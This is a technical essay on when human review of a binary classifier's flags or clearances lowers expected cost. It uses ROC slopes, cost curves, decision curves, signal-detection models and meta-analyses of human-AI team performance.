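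Yu and colleagues count unequal error costs and the cost of review when they compare whole systems. Their classifier predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. In their illustrative scenario, a miss costs as much as 100 reviews and a false alarm as much as three. An automatic system with its threshold set for these costs had an average daily cost of 0.596 reviews. One hand-designed rule sent 93% of the classifier's errors to a reviewer, but it cost more than the automatic system, at 1.244, because it sent 75% of all days. A rule that sent only the 31% of days on which the classifier was least confident cost 0.416.

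In *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026) calculate the break-even review price as above, dividing the saving in error costs by the share of cases reviewed. On 15 datasets, they tested systems that send a case to a person when the evidence does not single out one label. With a false positive costing 1, the break-even price rose from 0.82 to 4.35 as the cost of a miss rose from 5 to 50. This increase is expected, but the formula assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes.

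The upper figure, a break-even price of 4.35, also calls for caution. Flagging everybody costs less than 1 per case at any cost ratio, so review can never save more than 1 per case over a baseline that does at least as well. With such a baseline, review could break even at 4.35 only if fewer than 23% of cases were reviewed. In tests where a miss cost 10, the two versions of the system that Singh and colleagues report sent an average of 38% and 72% of cases to review. Unless review was much rarer at the higher miss cost, the baseline was probably worse than flagging everybody.

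### The test as a slope

The break-even condition has a simple geometric form. Plot each system as a point, with its FPR on the horizontal axis and its TPR on the vertical axis. This is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) graph. Provost and Fawcett show that systems with equal expected cost lie on a straight line, which they call an iso-performance line, with slope

(1 − π)·C_FP / (π·C_FN) = (1 − π)/(π·r)

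Equal-cost lines further up and to the left have lower expected costs. Review that costs nothing lowers expected cost if it moves the system above the line through the classifier's point. At 2% prevalence and a cost ratio of r = 10, the lines have a slope of 4.9, so review that raises FPR by one percentage point must raise TPR by more than 4.9 points to lower expected cost.

In the running example, checking flags moves the system down and to the left, from (0.05, 0.90) to (0.01, 0.81). The segment between these points has a slope of 2.25, so checking flags lowers expected cost when the equal-cost lines are steeper than that. Checking clearances moves the system up and to the right along a segment with a slope of about 5.3, so it lowers expected cost when the equal-cost lines are shallower than that. Equal-cost lines with a slope of 4.9 satisfy both conditions.

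The graph helps when costs are known only roughly. Provost and Fawcett describe a setting with five negatives for every positive, where a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss costs $200 to $250. The slopes then run from 0.2 to 0.5. If the classifier and reviewer of the running example worked there, checking flags would raise the error cost throughout that range and checking clearances would lower it, so choosing between them would not require better cost estimates. Provost and Fawcett also consider slopes from 0.5 to 3. That range includes 2.25, the break-even slope for checking flags, so whether to check them would depend on the true slope.

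If each review costs k, the new point's TPR must be above the old line by at least k × share reviewed/(π·r). For flagged-only review at r = 10 and k = 0.1, the required margin is about 0.03 and the actual margin is 0.106. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* also accounts for the costs and harms of testing when it compares combinations of up to three medical tests. Combinations on the upper edge of the ROC graph offer the best trade-offs between true and false positive rates, but they may not be the best choices once those costs and harms are included.

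### Cost curves

An ROC graph shows the rates directly, but the reader has to judge slopes to compare costs. Drummond and Holte's cost curves put expected cost on the vertical axis instead. The horizontal axis combines prevalence and the error costs into one number between 0 and 1:

x = π·C_FN / [π·C_FN + (1 − π)·C_FP]

This is the share of the worst possible error cost that comes from misses. If the two errors cost the same, x is just the prevalence. Dividing the expected cost by the cost of getting every case wrong gives the height of the curve:

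Normalised cost = (1 − TPR)·x + FPR·(1 − x)

Each system with fixed rates is therefore a straight line, running from its FPR at x = 0 to its miss rate at x = 1. For the running example, with free review:

| System | Height at x = 0 | Height at x = 1 | Height at x = 0.17 (2% prevalence, r = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.058 |
| Flags reviewed | 0.010 | 0.19 | 0.041 |
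| Clearances reviewed | 0.060 | 0.05 | 0.058 |
| All cases reviewed | 0.020 | 0.14 | 0.040 |

The line for reviewed flags crosses the classifier's line at x = 0.31, and reviewing flags lowers expected cost when x is smaller than that. Every pair of prevalence and cost ratio in the earlier table of free-review limits gives this same x, including a prevalence of 0.2% with a cost ratio of 222 and 10% with 4. The line for reviewed clearances crosses the classifier's line at x = 0.16, and reviewing clearances lowers expected cost when x is larger than that.

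Cost curves also show when a classifier has a lower expected cost than flagging nobody or flagging everybody. Flagging nobody gives the diagonal that rises from 0 to 1, and flagging everybody gives the one that falls from 1 to 0. Drummond and Holte call the interval where a classifier lies below both diagonals its operating range. The classifier alone has an operating range of 0.053 to 0.90, and checking its flags changes this to 0.012 to 0.84. At 2% prevalence, the lower limit falls from r = 2.7 to r = 0.6, so free review makes the system useful at cost ratios where the classifier alone would be worse than flagging nobody. Below 0.6, review still lowers the classifier's expected cost, but flagging nobody has a lower expected cost than either system.

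Researchers can easily overlook whether a classifier is worth using at the cost ratios they test. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a 1999 comparison of training methods, which had used cost ratios of up to 10 to 1. On one dataset, the ratios of 5 to 1 and 10 to 1 fell outside the operating range of every decision tree they trained, so none of the trees was worth using at those ratios.

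When review has a price, x alone no longer determines the cost, but the line stays straight if the cost ratio is fixed and only prevalence varies. At r = 10 and k = 0.1, the line for reviewed flags runs from 0.015 to 0.199 and crosses the classifier's line at x = 0.26, which corresponds to the 3.4% break-even prevalence found earlier.

Suppose the prevalence is between 1% and 4% and the cost ratio is between 5 and 20. Then x could lie between 0.05 and 0.45, on either side of the crossing at 0.31. With the false-positive cost fixed at 1, the gain depends on π, r and their product, so if the two are independent, the expected gain is the gain at their average values. At a prevalence of 2.5% and r = 12.5, checking flags saves about 109 per 10,000 cases before the reviewer's pay and 38 after it at k = 0.1. Review therefore lowers the expected cost, although it would raise the cost if prevalence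 and the cost ratio were both at their upper limits.

The rates are estimates, usually made from the same test cases for both systems. Drummond and Holte warn against judging the difference by whether two separate confidence intervals overlap, because the systems' results on the same cases are correlated. They instead resample the cases, keeping both systems' labels with each case, and plot the cost difference for each resample. This method suits a reviewed system especially well, because the reviewed system keeps the classifier's label wherever the reviewer does not intervene.

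### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually make the comparison with *net benefit*, which counts true positives and subtracts false positives at an exchange rate. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula, which in the present notation is

Net benefit = π·TPR − (1 − π)·FPR·w

The threshold probability is 1/(1 + r), so w, the odds at that threshold, equals 1/r. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero. Review changes net benefit by the value of the gain formula divided by r, so the two methods always give the same answer about whether review lowers expected cost.

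A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability, with prevalence held fixed. For a yes-or-no test, *Extensions to decision curve analysis* treats a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0, so the two rates stay the same along the whole curve. At 2% prevalence, the running example gives these values, in true positives per 10,000 cases:

| Threshold probability (r) | 2% (49) | 5% (19) | 10% (9) | 20% (4) |
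|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everybody | 0 | −316 | −889 | −2,250 |
| Classifier alone | 170 | 154 | 126 | 58 |
| Flags reviewed, free | 160 | 157 | 151 | 138 |
| Flags reviewed, k = 0.1 | 159 | 153 | 144 | 121 |
| Clearances reviewed, free | 178 | 159 | 125 | 44 |
| Clearances reviewed, k = 0.1 | 159 | 110 | 22 | −189 |

If everyone involved would act at some probability between 10% and 20%, they should all want the flags checked, even if they disagree about the exact threshold. If some would act at 2%, the curves cross within the range of their thresholds, so whether to check the flags depends on whose threshold applies.

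Vickers and colleagues illustrate the method with hypothetical men who have a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors could offer a biopsy to all of them or only to those who are positive on a second test, which is a form of flagged-only review. High-grade cancer has a prevalence of 10% in this group, and the second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Using it would miss 60% of the high-grade cancers but spare 90% of the other men a biopsy. The break-even formula gives r = 9 × 0.9/0.6 = 13.5, and the second test has the lower expected cost when r is below that value. A doctor whose threshold for biopsy is a 10% risk has r = 9 and should therefore prefer the second test, while one whose threshold is 5% has r = 19 and should prefer a biopsy for everyone.

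The cost of review can be treated as what Vickers and colleagues call test harm. They ask how many patients a doctor would be willing to put through a perfect test to find one case, and subtract the reciprocal of that number from the net benefit. For review, the harm applies only to the cases that the reviewer sees. At r = 10 and k = 0.1, one true positive is worth 100 reviews. At 2% prevalence, reviewing the flagged cases produces the equivalent of 21 extra true positives for 670 reviews. That is one for every 32 reviews, well under the limit of 100, so review lowers the expected cost.

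The same calculation can rule out an extra test. *A simplified MyProstateScore2.0 for high-grade prostate cancer* compares an 18-gene test with a 7-gene version and concludes that the larger test is not worthwhile in practice. In one comparison, doctors would have to accept about 229 of the larger tests for each additional true positive. Small changes in data processing moved this figure between 126 and 1,369. The figure is calculated by dividing by the improvement in accuracy, so when that improvement is small, a little uncertainty in it changes the result a lot. The same would happen with a reviewer who barely changes the error rates.

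Net benefit can count avoided false positives instead of true positives. At r = 10, the free gain equals either 21 more true positives or 212 fewer false positives. The unit changes how large the improvement looks but not which system is better. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes the net benefit for treated patients from that for untreated patients.

### The case against threshold-free scores

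Many evaluators avoid choosing a cost ratio by using a score that covers all thresholds. The most common is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. In a 2025 critique, Flores, Schiff and colleagues argue that evaluators should instead start from the consequences of the decisions. They ask whether cases compete for a fixed number of positive labels and whether the relative cost of the errors is known.

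AUC suits decisions in which cases compete for a varying number of places, because only the ranking of cases then matters. Most medical and legal decisions are independent, since treating one patient need not prevent treating another. For independent decisions, AUC amounts to an average cost in which the model's scores determine the weight of each cost ratio. Flores and colleagues object to using a model trained to predict outcomes to determine how bad each error is.

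When the costs are uncertain, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging the error cost over a range of plausible thresholds. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, equals the average error cost when every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Critics had objected that most of those thresholds are irrelevant to any given decision. Flores and colleagues agree, and limit the average to a range that the user chooses. In their survey of three conferences, fewer than 15% of the binary classifier papers at each conference used the Brier score.

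Their example concerns tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Recommended risk thresholds for prescribing it range from 1.66% to 3%. One of the four models they compared had the worst Brier score over all thresholds (0.0415, against 0.0263 for the others) but the best within the recommended range (0.000545, against 0.000662). Its errors at high thresholds worsened its overall score but would not affect any decision about the drug.

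The objection to AUC applies fairly strongly to human review. A final yes-or-no decision has only one point on the ROC graph, and joining it to (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of (TPR + 1 − FPR)/2. In the running example, checking flags lowers this area from 0.925 to 0.90, yet at r = 10 it also lowers the expected cost by about 30%, not counting the reviewer's pay. The area gives TPR and FPR equal weight, which at 2% prevalence is correct only if a miss costs 49 times as much as a false positive.

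The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, errs in the other direction. Checking flags raises it from 0.41 to 0.70, even at r = 50, where review raises the expected cost. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* finds a similar conflict among cancer tests at 20% prevalence. The most specific test had the highest F1, but the most sensitive one had the highest net benefit at a 5% threshold.

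Averaging over a plausible range is better than either score, but it still requires judgement. Talluri and Shete (2016), in *Using the weighted area under the net benefit curve*, propose weighting the thresholds when two decision curves cross within the range of interest. The choice of weights can determine whether review lowers the average cost. Suppose the threshold probability for the running example lies between 2% and 10%, so that the cost ratio r lies between 49 and 9. Free review of flags lowers the average cost if every threshold in that range is equally likely and the two error costs always add up to the same total, but raises it if every cost ratio in the range is equally likely and a false positive always costs 1. The break-even threshold of 4.4% lies inside the range, so an organisation has to decide which costs are more plausible before it can use an average to decide on review.

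## How much can a reviewer add beyond moving the classifier's threshold?

The break-even conditions above compare review with leaving the classifier as it is. But an organisation that finds 490 false positives too many can also raise the classifier's threshold. Like checking flags, this removes false positives and loses some true positives, but it costs nothing per case. A reviewer is therefore worth paying only if the improvement over the classifier alone, at its best threshold, is worth more than the price of review.

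### What a stricter threshold achieves

To predict the effect of a new threshold, we need to know how TPR and FPR move together. Analysts often assume a *two-normal model*, in which the scores of negative cases follow one normal curve and the scores of positive cases follow another of the same width, further to the right. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the two means, in standard deviations. Earlier it measured how well a reviewer tells the classifier's errors from its correct outputs. Here it measures how well the classifier tells positives from negatives:

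d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR) = 1.28 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.93

Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, so we can find the TPR that goes with any FPR. The reviewer in the running example lowers the FPR to 0.01, where z is −2.33. A threshold strict enough to give the same FPR has z(TPR) = 2.93 − 2.33 = 0.60, or a TPR of about 0.73, compared with 0.81 with review. Both systems leave 98 false positives, but the reviewed one catches 162 of the 200 positives, while the stricter classifier catches about 145.

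A slightly worse reviewer would catch fewer positives than the stricter threshold. If they confirmed 75% of the correct flags instead of 90%, and still only 20% of the false ones, TPR′ would be 0.675 and the system would catch 135 positives, ten fewer. This reviewer still confirms correct flags at almost four times the rate of false ones. At a cost ratio of 5, they would lower the total error cost from 590 to 423, so they would pass the earlier test if review were free. But the best threshold for that cost ratio lowers it to about 369 without a reviewer. To match the stricter threshold at an FPR of 0.01, a reviewer who confirms 20% of the false flags must confirm at least 81% of the correct ones.

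Real scores may not follow normal curves. Instead of relying on the normal-curve model, an organisation with labelled test cases and stored scores can apply the stricter threshold to those cases and count the errors. If a vendor supplies only a yes-or-no label, the buyer can't move the threshold, so the original classifier is still the right comparison.

The fairest comparison is between the reviewed system and the classifier alone at the threshold with the lowest expected cost, even if their FPRs differ. At that threshold, the ROC curve has the same slope as the equal-cost lines, which is 4.9 at 2% prevalence and r = 10. Under the two-normal model, this threshold gives a TPR of 0.82 and an FPR of 0.022. The next table compares the options per 10,000 cases, with k = 0.1 and totals calculated before rounding.

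| System | True positives | False positives | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold, no review | 180 | 490 | 0 | 690 |
| Threshold with FPR of 0.01, no review | 145 | 98 | 0 | 646 |
| Best threshold, no review | 164 | 220 | 0 | 577 |
| Original threshold, flags reviewed | 162 | 98 | 670 | 545 |
| Best threshold without review, then flags reviewed | 148 | 44 | 384 | 604 |

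Review at the original threshold still has the lowest cost, but moving the threshold without review would achieve 113 of the 145 it saves, so the reviewer adds only 32. The break-even cost of a review falls from about a third of the cost of a false positive to about 0.15 of it.

The range of cost ratios that favour review also shrinks. At k = 0.1, checking flags lowered expected cost compared with the fixed threshold for any r below 18. Compared with the best threshold for each r, it does so only when r is between about 4 and 15, if the reviewed system keeps its original threshold. At lower ratios, a very strict threshold removes false positives at a lower expected cost than a reviewer can. At higher ratios, a threshold looser than the reviewed system's catches enough additional positives to outweigh the extra false alarms.

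### Why the threshold should change when a reviewer arrives

The last row of the table shows that adding a person to check the classifier's flags raises the cost from 577 to 604 if the classifier has already been tuned to perform as well as it can alone. Many organisations would find that order natural. The same person lowers the cost to 545 when checking flags from the looser original threshold.

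Review changes the cost of a flag. Without review, a false flag costs 1 and a correct flag saves 10. The reviewer confirms 20% of false flags, so with review a false flag costs 0.2 on average, plus 0.1 for the review, or 0.3 in total. The reviewer confirms 90% of correct flags, so a correct flag saves 9 on average, minus 0.1 for the review, or 8.9. Flagging a case is therefore worthwhile when its probability of being positive exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 8.9), or about 3%, instead of 9%. In the two-normal model, this corresponds to an FPR of 0.051, almost exactly the threshold at which the example began. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's two confirmation rates stay the same at every threshold, which may not be true of real reviewers.

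Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, model an alarm and a human operator who monitor partly correlated noisy signals about the same process, as in automated factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms. When the alarm sounds, the operator may examine the data and confirm or reject it. Designers usually set the alarm to give the best detection and false alarm rates on its own. Sorkin and Woods show that this setting is not the best for the alarm and operator together, and that their joint performance depends heavily on how the alarm's threshold interacts with the operator's way of monitoring. They expect large gains from setting the alarm with the operator's workload in mind. A loose threshold does not help if it produces more alarms than the operator has time to examine.

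### The most that two detectors can achieve

The comparison so far has taken the reviewer's rates as given. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, instead ask what the best possible user of a yes-or-no aid could achieve. They treat the user as a second detector with a d′ of their own and look for the highest d′ that the pair can reach. Their model rests on six assumptions:

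- The user and the organisation face the same costs.
- Those costs do not depend on what the aid indicated.
- The user's evidence follows two normal curves of equal width, which an alert does not alter.
- Events are independent over time.
- Among positives, and likewise among negatives, the user's information is uncorrelated with the aid's.
- Every decision is a choice between two categories.

In their model, the ideal user follows the two-threshold policy described earlier. In the notation used here, the evidence must favour a positive by at least these ratios:

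After an alert: [(1 − π)/(π·r)] × FPR/TPR

After no alert: [(1 − π)/(π·r)] × (1 − FPR)/(1 − TPR)

In one example, the aid and the user both have a d′ of 1, a miss costs twice as much as a false positive, and positives and negatives are equally common. On a scale where zero lies midway between the curves for positives and negatives, a user working alone should report a positive when the evidence is above −0.693. This cut-off falls to −1.321 after an alert and rises to 0.313 if there is no alert.

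The ratio between the two evidence cut-offs depends only on the aid's TPR and FPR. Prevalence, the error costs and the user's own ability shift both cut-offs by the same factor. For the classifier in the running example, the ratio is 18 × 9.5, or 171.

To find the ceiling, Meyer and Kuchar tried many thresholds for the aid, gave the user the best cut-offs for each, and kept the highest combined d′. The results fit a simple approximation, where dH is the user's d′ and dA the aid's:

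Combined d′ ≈ √(dH² + dA² − 0.3·dH·dA)

Two detectors that share all their evidence could reach a sensitivity of √(dH² + dA²). The subtracted term reflects the loss from reducing the aid's evidence to a yes or no.

| Aid alone | User alone | Best pair (computed) | Best pair (approximation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.06 | 2.10 |

The gain is largest when the user and the aid are about equally good. A user with a d′ of 1 adds 0.3 to an aid with the same d′, but only 0.06 to an aid with a d′ of 2. The approximation becomes unreliable when one is much worse than the other. If the weaker d′ is less than 0.3 times the stronger, the approximation puts the best pair below its better member, which is impossible because an ideal user could always ignore the weaker source.

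In the running example, the reviewer has a d′ of 2.12 on flagged cases. If that held for all cases, the formula would allow a combined d′ of about 3.35, compared with 2.93 for the classifier alone. The system with reviewed flags reaches 3.20, so this reviewer already captures much of the available gain.

Such figures are ceilings, and Meyer and Kuchar think that they are probably too high, because users and aids often receive correlated information. Under the two-normal model we can calculate how much correlation matters. If two detectors share all their evidence and its correlation within each class is ρ, their best combined d′ is

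√[(dH² + dA² − 2ρ·dH·dA)/(1 − ρ²)]

If the correlation between their evidence is ρ = 0.5, two detectors that each have a d′ of 1 reach a combined d′ of only 1.15, compared with 1.41 if their evidence is independent. At the same correlation, a person with a d′ of 1 adds nothing to a classifier with a d′ of 2, because the classifier's score already includes everything relevant that the person sees. A reviewer who is weaker than the classifier therefore needs information that the classifier lacks, such as from a phone call to the claimant or an unscanned document.

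### Too much trust and too little

A real user can make the pair perform worse than its better member alone, which an ideal user never does. Meyer and Kuchar measure trust by comparing the gap between the user's two cut-offs with the optimal gap. If the gap is too small, the user gives too little weight to the aid, and in the extreme the pair performs like the user alone. If it is too large, the user ends up copying the aid, and the pair performs like the aid alone.

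Whether trusting the aid too much or too little does more harm depends on whether the user or the aid is better. When the aid's d′ is half the user's, trusting it too much can make the pair perform worse than the user alone, while ignoring it loses almost nothing. When the aid's d′ is three times the user's, trusting it too little makes the pair perform worse than the aid alone. If the two are about equally good, relying entirely on either one works roughly as well as relying on the better one, so misplaced trust loses only the gain from combining them. Pairs of very unequal ability therefore gain little from combining their judgments and risk a larger loss.

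The reviewer who confirmed only 75% of the correct flags trusted the classifier too little. Their d′ on flagged cases is about 1.5, roughly half the classifier's, so they should have been less ready to overturn its flags. Suppose they kept the same d′ but let half of the false flags stand instead of a fifth. They would then confirm about 94% of the correct flags, giving a TPR′ of 0.842 at an FPR′ of 0.025. The classifier alone has a TPR of 0.833 at that FPR, so the reviewer would slightly improve on it by overturning fewer flags.

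*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds conditions under which showing people an informative AI signal makes their decisions strictly worse. Its model separates how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's from the mistakes people make when combining the two.

### Advice helps only those who can tell when it is wrong

A simpler argument gives much the same result without normal curves. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) imagine an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user reviews all the advice and accepts half, without being able to tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left to decide and is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%, so the user would do better to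 accept all the advice (70%) or ignore it all (60%).

If the user accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%, which is better than the unaided user but worse than the aid's 70%. Accuracy would be 88% if the user's and the aid's errors were independent and somebody picked the right answer whenever either of them had it. Lehner and colleagues conclude that considering advice is counterproductive unless the user can identify when the aid, or their own judgement, is likely to be wrong.

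In a yes-or-no task, rejecting the advice means giving the opposite answer, which is right whenever the advice is wrong. With an aid that is right 70% of the time, a user who rejects advice at random half of the time is right 50% of the time. A user who accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice can partly tell correct advice from wrong, but is still right only 70% of the time, the same as the aid alone. To be more accurate than this aid, a user has to reject wrong advice at more than 7/3 times the rate at which they reject correct advice.

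Lehner and colleagues also consider a user who could solve only problems that the aid solves too. Accuracy in this case is 61% when the penalty for lost time is included, five points lower than when the user's success is unrelated to the aid's. They report 67% and describe the effect of such dependence as small, but their calculation omits that penalty.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove a general result in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* Suppose that the AI is more accurate than the person, and that any answer they agree on becomes the final decision. Then the pair is more accurate than either alone if and only if the person's overrides are right more often than they are wrong, because each right override adds one correct decision to the AI's total and each wrong one subtracts one. This condition gives both kinds of error equal weight and compares the pair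 with the AI at its existing threshold.

They applied it to seven studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI system, and then decided. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often clinicians were right when they disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | Overrides that were right |
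|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Gut bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Small bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

Clinicians and AI together did better than either alone in three studies, and in all three the clinicians had initially been more accurate than the AI. In the other four, clinicians mostly stuck to their first answer, which was usually a mistake when the more accurate AI disagreed. By Campagner and colleagues' counts, clinicians who had been right while the AI was wrong kept their answer 86% of the time, and those who had been wrong while the AI was right kept theirs 66% of the time. These counts are evidence against the paper's description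 of the four studies as a "dominance trap", in which a superior AI discourages people from correcting it.

*Beyond AI advice* reports nearly the same behaviour in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer to fake news. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and kept their own 80% of the time when it wrongly contradicted them. Correct contradictions were more common, so people wrongly overrode the AI in about 14% of all cases and rightly overrode it in about 10%. On average, they would have been more accurate if they had always followed the AI.

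One remedy is to have people decide without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* simulates a system in which one person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person settles any disagreement, also without seeing the AI's answer. The system was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But it requires much more human review than checking 670 flags in 10,000 cases, because one person must judge every case and a second must judge 22% to 49% of them.

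### Testing the theory with coloured dots

Clinical studies rarely show how well a perfect user of an aid would have done. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, chose an artificial task so that they could calculate this. Participants, mostly students, viewed images of random blue and orange dots and judged which colour was more common. Each dot had a 52% chance of being drawn in the dominant colour. Participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that they knew was right 93% of the time (d′ = 3). After every image, they learned whether they had been right.

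The aid improved performance in three experiments with 113 participants in total. In the first, the average hit rate rose from 0.82 to 0.90 and the false alarm rate fell from 0.14 to 0.10. Across the pooled experiments, d′ rose by 0.54. Bartlett and McCarley then compared the aided d′ with the predictions of seven rules for combining two judgements. They calculated each prediction from the participant's unaided ability.

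| Rule | Predicted d′ minus observed d′ |
|---|---|
| Weigh the aid's and the person's evidence by their reliability | 1.00 |
| Give the aid's and the person's evidence equal weight | 0.92 |
| Use the best cut-off after each answer from the aid | 0.69 |
| Answer "no" only when both do | 0.46 |
| Leave every decision to the better of the two | 0.29 |
| When they disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time at random | 0.11 |
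| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

People did better than a coin toss and about as well as someone who followed the aid in a random 93% of disagreements. They did worse than if the better detector, usually the aid, had made every decision. Aided people still did better than unaided people, so a study that compared only those two groups would have counted the aid a success and missed that people did worse with the aid than the aid would have done alone.

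After each answer from the aid, participants moved their cut-offs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, so they probably were not answering at random. Meyer and Kuchar describe the same habit, which psychologists call "sluggish beta", in many earlier experiments. People adjust too little to how common positives are, to the cost of errors, and to reliable advice. Meyer and Kuchar also found that people give worthless aids too much weight.

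In two of the three experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence. This could have raised performance above the best possible with a yes-or-no aid, but the gains in d′ were 0.48 and 0.58, similar to the 0.55 without the display. Awarding points for correct answers also made no clear difference.

In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants came close to ideal performance with an aid that was right 60% of the time, because the best strategy was to nearly ignore it. They used the aid very inefficiently when it was right 85% or 96% of the time. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), people searching for items in luggage fell even further short of the ideal than people had in the abstract task.

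### What the meta-analyses find

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked whether this shortfall is typical. They collected 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put accuracy, error and quality scores on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

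The combination beat people alone by 0.64, but was worse than the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results varied widely between experiments, and two features of an experiment explained part of the variation:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (*g*) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 |
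| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 |

In decision tasks, people choose among fixed options, as a reviewer of a binary classifier does, while in creation tasks they produce open-ended work such as text or images. The gain for creation tasks is estimated from only 34 comparisons and could be zero, although the difference between the two task types was statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the effect of relative ability with one study that used the same interface for different tasks and an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when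 to trust themselves. The reviewer's own accuracy on the organisation's cases is a useful early indicator of whether review will help, though under the theory of correlated evidence, a weaker reviewer may still help if they know something the classifier doesn't.

Comparing combinations with the better of two measured scores is slightly biased against them, because chance errors make the larger of two estimates too high on average. This bias is largest where people and AI are about equally accurate, and it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.54. For costly decisions, the comparison could also be biased in favor of combinations, because the experiments generally did not adjust the AI's threshold.

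The AI systems in those experiments are long outdated. The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the data, and gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons, from 54 experiments, also included the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 after removing eight outlying experiments.

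So the pattern has survived a change of technology, which suggests that it depends more on how people use advice than on the faults of any one generation of models. The new analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so even its models are mostly older than those in use in late 2026. Better models need not make reviewers more valuable. According to Meyer and Kuchar's results, a person of fixed ability can add less as the classifier improves, and people's tendency to trust good aids too little then does more harm. The update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but it tested many such features without correcting for multiple comparisons, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat these findings as ideas for experiments.

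Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) give the most hopeful reading of the older data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers in the first meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants, case by case, whether they had been right. Without this feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.17, and with it they did better by 0.12, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The contrast was sharper where the AI also explained its answers, with −0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it.

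No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Feedback also isn't always enough. In Bartlett and McCarley's coloured-dot task, participants received feedback on every image, including 50 practice images with the aid, and still did worse than the aid would have done alone. The lack of explanations might be why, since feedback can teach people when an aid fails only if something visible distinguishes its failures. Many real review jobs provide less feedback. For example, a reviewer who rejects an insurance claim as fraudulent may never learn whether it was honest.

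## Which cases are worth the price of review?

The policies so far send the reviewer every flag, every clearance or every case. In the running example, some flagged cases have a 5% probability of being positive and others 95%, yet each costs the same to review. If the classifier supplies a calibrated probability *p* for each case, an organisation can review only the cases where review is expected to save more than it costs.

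### The band for a perfect reviewer

Suppose first that the reviewer never makes a mistake, so that reviewing a case costs k and nothing more. Clearing the case without review costs p·C_FN on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p)·C_FP. Review is the cheapest of the three options when k is below both amounts, which means

k/C_FN < p < 1 − k/C_FP

With C_FP = 1, C_FN = 10 and k = 0.1, this band runs from 0.01 to 0.90. Review isn't worth its price below the band, where a miss is too unlikely, or above it, where a false alarm is too unlikely. A higher price narrows the band from both ends until it vanishes at k = C_FN·C_FP/(C_FN + C_FP), or about 0.91 here. This value is the expected error cost of a case at the classifier's best threshold, where clearing and flagging have the same expected cost, and it is the most that a review can save.

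Under the two-normal model, about 1,220 of the 10,000 cases in the running example fall inside the band. The classifier decides the rest, with 9 misses and 2 false positives. The total cost, including review, is 212, compared with 577 for the classifier alone at its best threshold. The difference of 365 is the most any reviewer could save at this price.

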